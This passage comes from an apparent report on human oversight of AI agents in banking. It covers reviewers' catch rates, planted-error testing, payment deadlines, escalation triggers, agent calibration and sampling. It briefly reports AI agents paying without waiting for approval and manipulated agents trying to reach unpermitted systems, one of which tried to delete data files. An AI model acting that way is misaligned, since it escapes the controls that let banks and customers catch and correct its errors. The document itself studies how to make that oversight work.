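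Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

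At that catch rate, the invented bank's reviewers would let 86 of the 100 errors through. There is good reason to expect bank staff to do better, because the testers' own files were not at risk, checking was not their job, and each request interrupted work they were trying to finish. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But the command in the study was obviously dangerous, and many of an agent's mistakes in a bank are harder to notice.

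Smaller studies help explain why people who do look still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their success varied widely between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. A refund reviewer makes the same mistake if she carefully confirms the amount, name and date but never checks whether the hotel has already paid.

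Better displays may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but consequential errors when they read a long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A similar display could shorten a bank's reviews without improving the catch rate, and reviewers' own opinions would be a poor guide to whether they were catching more errors.

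Much of this research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The findings are fairly consistent in direction, but a bank has to measure its own catch rate because it can't rely on one from these studies.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Banks can easily count how many proposals their reviewers approve, but the count depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers never reject a correct action, the share they reject is *e* × *c*. Very different pairs of numbers give the same result:

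| Actions the agent gets wrong | Reviewer's catch rate | Approval rate | Wrong actions approved, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 97% | 300 |
| 20% | 15% | 97% | 1,700 |

The first bank has a good agent and a perfect reviewer, and the third has neither, but their dashboards would look the same. A rise in approvals from 97% to 99% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully.

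Approvers also reject proposals for reasons other than errors. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may well be true, but users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds.

At low error rates, a manager can't judge a reviewer from a day's work. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each file gets through 96 in eight hours, and on average about one of them is wrong. If she catches 80% of the errors, she would still approve every file on 46% of days. On those days, a colleague who approves every file without reading it would have the same record.

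### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the work they review. Airports test their screeners this way with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag.

For refunds, the bank could take closed cases whose correct outcome it has already established, alter each one, and put them in the normal queue. It could change the amount or the account, for example, or remove an earlier refund from the evidence. The payment software must recognise these cases and refuse to execute them whatever the reviewer decides, or the test could cause wrong refunds. Anthropic's researchers avoided this danger by changing only the text that testers saw, so approval never ran the dangerous command.

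The catch rate is the number of planted errors that reviewers reject, divided by the number they see. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%. A bank would usually need to pool results across a team or over several weeks before drawing conclusions, and over a longer period before judging one person.

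Once the bank knows the catch rate, it can use the number of correct rejections to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 80 of the agent's real actions in a day and catch 80% of planted errors. The agent probably made about 100 errors (80 ÷ 0.8), so about 20 got through. If the catch rate were 40%, the same 80 rejections would imply about 200 errors, with about 120 getting through.

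This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the bank plants obvious errors, such as a $20,000 refund on a $200 charge, it will underestimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. A fair test would include mistakes like the double fees in Bank-World, where each posting looks right but the total is wrong. The bank should also report results separately for each type of error, since reviewers may catch nearly all the wrong amounts but almost none of the missing records.

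Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert by making mistakes less rare. Airports use them partly for this purpose, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and it also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image. Measurement is therefore a much stronger reason for banks to plant errors than improving attention.

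### What approval offers despite its misses

Approval can be useful even when approvers catch only a modest share of errors. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. When a named employee approves a refund, the customer, the bank's auditors and its regulator can ask her what she saw and why she agreed. Holding her responsible is fair only if the bank gave her the relevant evidence and enough time to read it.

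People may also prepare work more carefully when they know that a colleague will see it. In Cymek's second experiment, people whose marks would go to a second inspector spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The employees who write an AI agent's instructions and refund rules might respond the same way, but there is no evidence from the experiment that the agent itself would.

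The case for approval is strongest for actions the bank cannot undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for human supervision while an agent is working, because its errors can be costly or irreversible and testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions. Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit was far larger than its Revlon payment, but it stayed on the bank's own books and was reversed within hours. The Revlon money went to other firms, and the bank spent two years in court over the part they would not return. A check made after the money has gone can't stop such a payment, but even approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about one in seven.

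## How much time do payment and credit rules leave for approval?

An approver can stop a bad payment only if she reaches it before the bank has to send it. The time she has for a review ranges from none to several weeks. In the euro area, an instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds, while a US bank has 30 days to answer a completed loan application. The table starts with the shortest deadline.

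| Action | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Instant credit transfer in euros | The payer's bank receives the order, at any hour of any day | Money in the payee's account within 10 seconds |
| Same-day payment over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's large-value system | Nothing; the deadline is a time of day | 6:45 p.m. Eastern for customers' payments, 7:00 p.m. for banks' own |
| Payment order to a US bank (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | The bank receives the order | Execute or reject the same day, unless the order sets a later date |
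| Ordinary electronic transfer in the EU or UK | The payer's bank receives the order, or the next business day starts if the order came after the cut-off | Money at the payee's bank by the end of the next business day |
| Return of a debit on ACH, the US network for payroll and bills | The debit settles | Start of the second banking day afterwards |
| UK transfer delayed for suspected fraud | The payer's bank receives the order | End of the fourth business day afterwards |
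| US credit application (Regulation B) | The bank receives a completed application | Notice of the decision within 30 days |
| Return of an ACH debit that a consumer did not authorise | The debit settles | Start of the banking day after the 60th calendar day |

An AI agent might prepare one of these payments or investigate one that a fraud filter has flagged. The agent and the reviewer must both finish their work before the deadline. The payment deadlines don't apply to the $200 credit for the hotel charge, because it is not a payment order from a customer. The bank has separate deadlines for answering her dispute.

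### Ten seconds

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), sets out what banks must do in the ten seconds. The payer's bank checks that the customer has the money, reserves or debits it, and sends the payment at once. The payee's bank must credit the money and confirm the credit. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the customer's account. Euro-area banks have had to offer these transfers since October 2025.

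A five-minute review takes 30 times as long as the regulation allows for the whole transfer. A person can therefore check the payment only before the time limit starts to run, and the regulation leaves few chances to do so. If a business submits a package of payments, the limit for each one starts when the bank separates it from the package. The bank must begin separating them immediately and finish as soon as possible, so it can't hold the package while a supervisor reads the list. Scheduled payments leave more time for review. If a customer asks on Monday for an instant transfer on Thursday at noon, the limit doesn't start until then, and a reviewer has three days.

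The bank must also check the payee's name before the customer authorises the transfer, and warn the customer if the name and account number don't match. So the customer is the last person who can stop a mistake in most instant payments.

When there is no time to review a payment, banks can do some checks separately from it, as they now do for EU asset freezes. Many banks used to compare the payer and payee of every transfer with sanctions lists. Their filters flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which involved nobody on the lists. Staff couldn't check the flagged instant transfers within the time limit, so banks rejected them. Under the regulation, banks now compare their customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer for that purpose.

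A bank could do something similar with an AI agent. People would decide in advance whom the agent may pay and how much, and software would check each payment against those limits. This works for facts the bank can establish beforehand, but it won't reveal that the agent has misread an invoice and is about to pay an approved supplier the wrong amount.

### A business day and its cut-off

Ordinary transfers leave more time. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK bank must get the money to the payee's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order, or a day later if the order is on paper. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, sets the same limits.

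The bank may set a cut-off time near the end of the day, after which an order counts as received on the next business day. If the cut-off is 5:00 p.m., the money from an order placed at 4:50 on Thursday must arrive by the end of Friday. An order placed at 5:10 counts as received on Friday, so the bank has until the end of Monday.

Payment systems have cut-offs too. If a US bank takes same-day orders until 5:00 p.m. Eastern and Fedwire accepts customers' payments until 6:45, reviewers have an hour and 45 minutes for the last orders of the day. An earlier customer cut-off would give reviewers more time, but customers who ordered after it would wait until the next business day.

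### Reject, hold or check before accepting

A bank's options when a reviewer can't finish in time depend heavily on the country. Article 4A, the model law that US states have adopted for bank payment orders, gives the customer's bank a good deal of freedom. The bank doesn't have to accept an order unless it has agreed to, and it normally accepts by executing the order. Until then, a reviewer can check the order, and the bank can reject it by notifying the customer. If the bank neither executes nor rejects an order that the customer had the money to cover, it may owe the customer interest.

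The bank at the receiving end has less freedom because it can accept a payment by doing nothing. If the sender's account with that bank covers the payment, the bank automatically accepts it at the start of the next business day unless it rejects the order before then or, in general, within an hour afterwards. An ACH debit also stands if the receiving bank misses the return deadline. In both cases, if the workflow is still waiting for an approver when the deadline passes, the payment stands without her approval.

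UK and EU banks have less room to refuse a payment. If an order meets the conditions in the customer's contract, the bank must execute it unless doing so would be unlawful. If it refuses, it must normally tell the customer and give its reasons. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a weak reason to refuse a payment, unless the contract allows for it.

The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the agent's work before there is an order to execute. For example, if an agent helps a business customer turn invoices into payments, a bank employee can check the draft payments before the customer authorises them. No execution deadline applies to a draft, although the customer still has to wait.

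### The UK power to delay a suspicious payment

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold some payments for longer. The government created the power to combat frauds in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* limit it to sterling payments that the customer has authorised and that take place wholly within the UK, and exclude payments initiated by or through the payee, such as direct debits.

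To delay a payment, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must do so by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police or the payee's bank, and decide whether to go ahead. The delay can last only as long as this takes, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order.

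Suppose a customer orders a £9,000 transfer at 2:00 p.m. on Monday, and an agent that investigates fraud alerts sends it to a person. With no bank holidays, the bank has two deadlines:

- By the end of Tuesday, it must execute the payment, refuse it, or establish grounds for suspicion and tell the customer about the delay. The notice must include the reasons and anything the bank needs from her.
- By the end of Friday, it must execute or refuse a payment that it has delayed.

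If nobody reads the alert until Wednesday morning, the bank has missed the first deadline and can no longer use the power, however suspicious the payment looks. Much of the time for review therefore falls before the bank can use the four-day limit.

Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank's suspicion must have "an objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge that a fraud has happened. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, because ordinary customers sometimes make them. An agent's note that £9,000 is ten times the customer's normal transfer would probably not be enough by itself, but a note that the payee's account had received money from three other fraud victims would be much stronger.

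The power to delay a payment also doesn't cover an agent's possible mistakes. If a bank suspects that its agent copied the wrong account number, it has good reason to correct the payment quickly, but it can't use the power because it doesn't suspect fraud. A long queue isn't a ground for delay either.

According to the FCA, the bank must send the payment as soon as it has established that it should, so it can't treat the fourth day as its normal deadline. Meanwhile the money stays in the customer's account and counts towards her interest, but she can't spend it. The bank must compensate her for interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late-payment fee on a credit card, but not for the profit on an investment she missed. It owes this compensation even if it eventually refuses the payment.

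Firms asked the FCA what to do when the four days end and the bank is still suspicious but has learned nothing more. The FCA answered that delaying a payment doesn't change the conditions under which a bank may refuse it, so a reviewer has to decide on the evidence she has. Banks should also record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted and whether the payment went ahead. A bank could use those records to see how often its agent's flags delayed legitimate payments.

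### The EU's replacement rules

The EU plans to replace PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which had not become law by early December 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October. The European Parliament's economic committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud refund rules will start between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, banks should plan around the deadlines in PSD2 and the Instant Payments Regulation.

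The new rules are likely to increase checking before payment. An April 2026 version from the Council of the EU would require the payer's bank to monitor each transaction for fraud before executing it. If the bank couldn't show that both it and the payee's bank had done their monitoring, it would have to refund the payer. The monitoring wouldn't have to be done by a person, and for a ten-second transfer only software could do it in time.

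### How a five-minute review misses the cut-off

Suppose six reviewers at the invented bank handle the payments that its agent escalates. Each works eight hours a day and takes five minutes per review, so together they can complete 576 reviews a day. The agent escalates 300 payments a day, which keeps the reviewers busy about half the time, so a manager might reasonably wonder whether the bank needs all six.

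But businesses often pay their bills late in the day, and 100 of the 300 escalations arrive in the hour before the cut-off. Each review takes five minutes, so each reviewer can finish 12 in that hour and the team clears 72. The other 28 miss the cut-off.

Reviewers can finish at most 72 cases, and only if each reviewer has a case waiting from the first minute. If the 100 cases arrive evenly, one every 36 seconds, and reviewers take them in order, they finish 67. They finish none of the cases that arrive in the last 20 minutes. A payment escalated 19 minutes before the cut-off waits about 15 minutes for a reviewer, which leaves less than five minutes to review it.

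Queues also form without an evening rush. In the standard textbook model, cases arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and one reviewer works through her own list. If she is busy for a share *u* of her time, then

average wait before review = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With five-minute reviews, the average wait is 5 minutes if a reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. When reviewers are already busy most of the time, giving them slightly more work therefore makes customers wait much longer. If six reviewers are each busy 90% of the time but take cases from one shared list, the average wait falls from 45 minutes to about 6, because a case no longer waits behind one slow review while another reviewer is free. A shared list would not prevent the 28 late payments, because more work arrives in that hour than six people can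 do.

The consequences of missing the cut-off depend on the rule behind it. A UK bank that received the orders on Tuesday afternoon can usually still send the 28 payments on Wednesday without breaking the law. A US bank that received them for execution that day must reject them or risk owing interest. In either country, the delay may hurt customers. A house sale can fall through because the money is a day late, or a company's staff may not get their wages on payday.

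The simplest improvement is to record each payment's actual deadline and review the most urgent first. If 40 of the 100 aren't due until the next day, six reviewers can clear the other 60 in 50 minutes. The bank can also set its customer cut-off earlier than the payment system's, so that the same six people have time to finish the 28 cases left after the first hour, which would take about 25 minutes. Otherwise, the bank needs nine reviewers for that hour. The extra three could come from other teams if the bank has trained them beforehand.

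Reviewers could also work faster. At 3.6 minutes per payment, they would get through all 100. But they would be most likely to miss errors that they can see only by opening another record, such as an earlier refund.

### When nobody answers in time

A timeout is the point at which the workflow stops waiting for an approver. Before launch, the bank has to choose what happens next, or the software's default setting will apply.

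Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten escalated payments is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Among the 72 payments they read, about seven are wrong, and one or two of those get through. If the workflow releases the 28 unread payments, nearly three more wrong ones go out. That is about twice as many errors as the reviewers miss, from fewer than half as many payments.

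Criminals who learn that a bank releases payments by default can also exploit the rule, either by submitting a fraudulent payment just before the cut-off or by sending enough odd-looking payments to fill the queue. Rules in force since October 2024 require UK banks to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud.

If the workflow refuses all 28 instead, it stops the three wrong payments but also about 25 correct ones. In the UK or EU, the bank may have had no right to refuse the correct ones. Some customers will order the payment again, which adds to the next day's queue and may cause a double payment if the original order is still active.

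A better workflow keeps a case open when its review times out. Perhaps 30 minutes before the cut-off, it moves cases that nobody has opened to a second team. If the cut-off passes without a decision, it marks the payment as unsent, notifies the customer, and gives the case to a named employee along with the next legal deadline. The employee must then execute the payment, refuse it, or use a power to hold it if the conditions are met. The workflow shouldn't hold every payment overnight, because instant transfers can't wait that long and other payments may already be close to their legal time limit.

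The right default depends on the action:

| Waiting for approval | What the workflow should do at timeout | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large transfer to another bank | Keep it unsent while the law allows, and pass it to a named person | The bank may not get the money back |
| Instant transfer | Nothing, because the workflow should never wait for a person; software applies limits set in advance | The whole transfer has ten seconds |
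| Small credit to the bank's own customer | Post it and review it the next day | The bank can correct its own ledger, and the customer gets her money |
| Loan application | Alert a manager well before day 30; do not approve or deny it automatically | Either mistake can harm the applicant for years |

The payment software has to enforce the timeout, because an agent may pay without waiting for an answer, as one did in Rupawalla's tests. If a reviewer approves Tuesday's payment on Wednesday, the software should also check that nobody has sent a replacement.

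Loan applications have the longest of these deadlines, but lenders can still miss it. Under Regulation B, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the reason is that nobody reviewed the application in time, she has nothing to correct before applying again. If a pay slip is missing, the lender can tell her that the application is incomplete and what she needs to send. An agent can find that gap on the first day, but if the file then waits three weeks for a reviewer, the lender has used most of the time the rule allows.

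## How does a bank choose which actions to escalate to a person?

A bank can shorten its reviewers' queue by sending them fewer cases, but then more mistakes take effect without prior review. Under exception-only escalation, the bank makes this choice by setting triggers, which are conditions that send a proposed action to a person before it runs.

### Rules, scores and the agent's own doubts

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule that software can check. For example, the bank might escalate any refund above $1,000, any payment to a new payee, or any credit to a card other than the one the hotel charged. Staff know in advance which actions the rule will escalate, and an auditor can later confirm that it worked. But someone has to think of each danger first, and a limit on single postings can miss a larger total. A $200 limit on each posting could have missed the $204 credit that Gemini split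 into two deposits, so the limit should apply to the total the agent pays on one claim.

A bank can choose which actions to escalate using scores that combine many facts. An anomaly score measures how far an action departs from the usual pattern, which helps with dangers that nobody listed. A risk score uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how likely the action is to be wrong. An anomaly score often flags correct actions, such as a customer's first £9,000 payment. It can also miss repeated errors. If the agent misreads the date on every overseas claim, its wrongful refusals soon become part of the usual pattern.

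A bank can also escalate an action when the agent is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the bank can prompt the agent to rate its confidence, look at the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, or run the case several times and compare the answers. Because the agent processes the whole file, its uncertainty may reflect problems that no rule covers, such as a blurred receipt or two conflicting records. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In Bank-World's supplier-payment task, nearly every attempt produced the same wrong figure.

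A bank can use all three triggers and escalate an action if any one of them is met. Whichever triggers it uses, software outside the agent should apply them and hold the action until a person responds, since agents sometimes pay without waiting for an answer.

### One refund at Singapore's checkpoint

Singapore's white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), puts triggers in this kind of checkpoint. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the paper starts from the fact that agents act faster than people can practically intervene. The checkpoint therefore has to keep agents within limits the firm has already set.

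Suppose an agent proposes a $1,800 refund at a bank that escalates refunds above $1,000. The amounts are invented, but the order of the steps follows the framework.

1. The agent submits the proposed credit to the checkpoint, which confirms that the bank has registered this agent.
2. The checkpoint finds the controls that apply. This agent may post refunds, but the $1,000 limit covers them.
3. Because $1,800 is over the limit, the checkpoint sends the proposal to a reviewer. It could have let a $200 credit run, and it could have blocked a type of action that the agent has no authority to take.
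4. The checkpoint records the proposal, how it handled the proposal and why.
5. The reviewer approves, the credit posts, and the bank keeps the outcome with the rest of the record.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that firms keep the record to support review, accountability and remediation when an outcome differs from what they intended. If the $1,800 turns out to be wrong, the bank can use the record to see whether the agent misread the claim, the limit was too high or the reviewer missed the error.

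SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie adds that it doesn't set out what supervisors expect or anticipate what they might require later. A bank that follows it still has to choose its own threshold for escalation, such as $1,000.

### The Financial Stability Board's triggers

The Financial Stability Board's final guidance also lets each bank set its own numbers. Human oversight is one of the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, which firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

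The Financial Stability Board's June consultation draft already covered most of what an escalation policy needs. It suggested that firms require human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. It also mentioned low confidence scores as a trigger for escalation, and gave the example of a chatbot that alerts an employee when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. Firms would define when to switch between forms of oversight, based on performance figures or users' requests.

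The final version gives firmer advice than this list of options. It calls for risk-based triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. CNA reports that the board strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

A bank that escalates actions based on risk can't use a single trigger for everything an agent does. A $1,000 limit may suit refunds to the bank's own customers, but it makes little sense for a change of address, which moves no money but can let a criminal take over an account.

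The board also warns in the final guidance that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts, according to a passage quoted by PYMNTS. A bank that set its limits when the agent could only read accounts should therefore set them again before the agent can post credits. The guidance also describes tests at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports. A manipulated agent may report no uncertainty, so a bank needs fixed rules for forbidden actions even if its agent is good at reporting uncertainty.

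The Financial Stability Board said in its draft that monitoring may in some cases need to be continuous or done by AI, but that firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* goes further and presents AI monitoring as the draft's answer to the limits of human review at scale. The Board also recommended investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged. An escalation trigger encourages that habit if it sends reviewers hundreds of correct cases a day.

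### When a review is worth its cost

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out how to set such a trigger in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. He let the machine reject a character, leaving it for someone else to identify. The machine should do this when its chance of being wrong is high enough that the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from a rejection.

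A bank needs one more term, because its reviewers miss errors too. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss that a review could avoid, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *k* the cost of the review and the delay. Then

expected cost without review = *p* × *L*

expected cost with review = *k* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*)

The second is smaller when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

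so the bank should escalate any action whose error probability is above *k* ÷ (*L* × *c*). With a $4 review, a catch rate of 80% and a $200 loss, the threshold is 4 ÷ 160, or 2.5%. For a $5,000 loss it is 0.1%.

| Avoidable loss | Threshold if reviewers catch 80% | Threshold if reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.5% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At the invented bank, 1% of refunds are wrong, so an average $200 refund doesn't justify a review. The bank should escalate one only if something about it raises the probability of error above 2.5%. If the bank can't tell which refunds are more likely to be wrong, it can still use the formula to set a limit by amount. When every refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviews are worth their cost only for refunds above $500.

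The risk threshold for a $1 million transfer is one in 200,000. No score could establish that a particular transfer's risk is lower than that, so it makes sense for a person to approve every transfer of that size.

The formula should count only the loss that a review would avoid. If the bank can usually recover half of a mistaken credit from its own customer's account, the avoidable loss on $200 is about $100, and the threshold rises to 5%. Delay also raises the threshold. If waiting costs a customer $2 on top of the $4 review, the bank should escalate a $200 refund only when the chance of a mistake is above 3.75%. The formula leaves out the harm from correct refunds that reviewers reject by mistake, and counting it would raise the threshold further.

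*L* should include the customer's losses as well as the bank's. When an agent wrongly refuses a $200 refund, the bank keeps the money. If the bank enters only its own losses in the formula, it will conclude that refusals are never worth checking, and customers will pay for the agent's mistakes.

### How many errors escape at each setting

A score becomes useful once the bank knows how often cases with that score turn out to be wrong. Suppose the invented bank ranks a day's 10,000 refunds from most to least suspicious, and knows where the 100 wrong ones fall:

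| Refunds in order of score | Wrong refunds | Error rate | Errors that escape if the bank reviews this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 30 | 30% | 76 |
| Next 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 52 |
| Next 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 36 |
| Last 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 20 |

Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the refunds they check, so they would miss 20 of the day's 100 errors even if they checked every refund. Reviewing the first 500 refunds, or 5% of the day's total, stops 48 errors. Reviewing 500 chosen at random would stop about four.

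These figures form a trade-off curve. As the bank escalates a larger share of cases, the number of missed errors falls steeply at first and then levels off. A better score makes it fall faster. If a supplier advertises a trigger that finds 80% of errors, the bank also needs to know how many cases the trigger escalates, because the one in the table also finds 80% when the bank reviews 2,000 refunds a day.

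Chow's rule determines where on the curve to stop. For $200 refunds, the second group is worth reviewing because 400 reviews cost $1,600 and prevent $4,800 of losses. The third group isn't, because 1,500 reviews would cost $6,000 and prevent $3,200 of losses. A manager who looked only at the average could easily decide to review the third group too, because 4% of the first 2,000 refunds are wrong, which is above the 2.5% threshold.

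If each case were a $5,000 payment, even the last group's 0.25% would be above the threshold, so the bank should review every case. With the same scores, a bank may therefore need to escalate far more of one kind of action than another.

Many banks will want to set the threshold by the number of cases their staff can review. At this bank, three reviewers can handle 288 cases a day, so the manager raises the threshold until only about 288 are escalated. This keeps the queue short but leaves out 212 refunds that were worth reviewing. The trade-off curve at least shows the manager how much the bank loses by having too few reviewers.

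### Does an agent know when it is wrong?

To use an agent's stated confidence in Chow's rule, the bank needs that confidence to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the refunds the agent calls 95% certain are right. The confidence also needs to discriminate, meaning that it is lower for wrong actions than for right ones. An agent that calls every refund 99% certain and gets 99% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the bank choose which refunds to escalate.

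Recent evidence suggests that agents have some ability to tell which tasks they will get right, but their confidence is badly calibrated. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, although most predicted success better than chance. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. This is discouraging for banks, because the natural time to ask an agent how sure it is comes at the end, just before it posts the credit.

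Kaddour and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Asking the agent to look for faults in the work, rather than asking whether it was right, gave the best calibration. A bank could try this cheaply by running the model a second time to argue that the refund is wrong.

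Part of the cause may be how developers train and test models. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores one that admits doubt, so training for high scores rewards guessing.

None of this work used refunds or payments, and newer models may behave differently. A bank can correct for overconfidence if the agent is right more often when it states higher confidence. The bank groups reviewed refunds by the agent's stated confidence, calculates the share of correct decisions in each group, and uses that share in place of the agent's number. If 4% of the refunds that the agent calls 99% certain are wrong, the bank treats 99% as 96% and escalates those refunds if its threshold is above 96%. The correction is valid only until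 the model, its instructions or the mix of claims changes.

An error-rate threshold also works better for small losses than for large ones. To apply the 2.5% threshold, the bank has to distinguish refunds with a 1% chance of error from those with a 4% chance. For a $5,000 payment, it has to distinguish an error rate of one in 500 from one in 2,000, which takes thousands of checked cases in each group. A fixed limit on the amount is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a difference in error rates that the bank may be unable to measure.

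### Errors that set off no trigger

In the table above, the last 8,000 refunds include 20 wrong ones, and nothing about them looks suspicious. The hotel case could easily be one of them if the agent searches the wrong dates and misses the refund that the hotel has already paid. The customer is genuine, the amount is ordinary, and the agent's confidence is high because it has found no conflicting evidence. No rule is triggered and the score is low, so the bank posts the credit without escalating it to a person.

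When an agent is confidently wrong, more careful reviewers can't help, because the case never reaches them. Lowering the escalation threshold a little won't help much either, since these errors score far below it. A systematic error of this kind is worse, because reviewers won't see any of the affected cases.

The bank may also not notice that its triggers miss errors. If it reviews only escalated refunds, it learns the true outcome only for those. When it uses these outcomes to improve the risk score, the new score gets better at finding the kinds of errors the old one already found. The bank also can't draw the right-hand part of its trade-off curve, because it doesn't know how many errors are among the refunds it didn't escalate. Customer complaints reveal some of these errors, but a customer who gets $200 too much is unlikely to complain.

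Anti-money-laundering teams have had this problem for years. Their monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's activity crosses a threshold, such as a certain amount of cash paid in within a week, and investigators decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. To find out what the threshold misses, banks use below-the-line testing, in which investigators examine a sample of activity just under the threshold as if it had raised alerts. If many of these cases prove suspicious, the team lowers the threshold. The team also examines alerts just above the threshold, and may raise it if nearly all of them are harmless.

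A bank can do the same with refunds. Suppose it escalates any refund with a risk score above 80. Reviewers check 200 refunds with scores between 70 and 80 and find that eight are wrong. That is 4%, above the threshold for a $200 loss, so the bank should lower the trigger. If they find only one, the bank can keep the trigger at 80. The reviewers should search the records themselves, or they will miss the same hotel refund that the agent missed.

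The test is useful only if the bank acts on the result. In 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, imposed a $185 million penalty on U.S. Bank, which had capped its software's alerts based on how many its staff could handle. Below-the-line tests showed that the bank was failing to investigate and report thousands of suspicious transactions, and it responded by ending the tests. A bank that limits its AI agent's escalations to what its reviewers can handle could have the same problem.

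Below-the-line testing mostly finds errors close to the threshold, while errors made with the highest confidence are far from it. The bank can look for those only by sampling at random from everything it did not escalate, including refunds that look safe. This takes patience because, at an error rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 100 from the last 8,000 refunds would contain no errors on most days.

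## What can sampling after execution find, and how soon?

Sampling finished work corrects very few mistakes directly. If the invented bank reviews 2% of its 10,000 daily refunds, reviewers read 200 cases and find, on average, 1.6 of the day's 100 isolated errors. Requiring approval before execution would have stopped 80. But sampling costs $800 a day, compared with $40,000 for approval, and the bank can use the sample to learn something about the 9,800 refunds that nobody reads.

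The bank can use a sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, which helps it decide whether the agent should keep doing the work. It can also use the sample to discover a fault, such as regularly misreading dates, before the fault harms many customers. The estimate requires many cases, but the bank can usually wait a month for it. A single case may be enough to reveal a fault, which harms more customers each day it goes undiscovered.

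### Estimating the error rate

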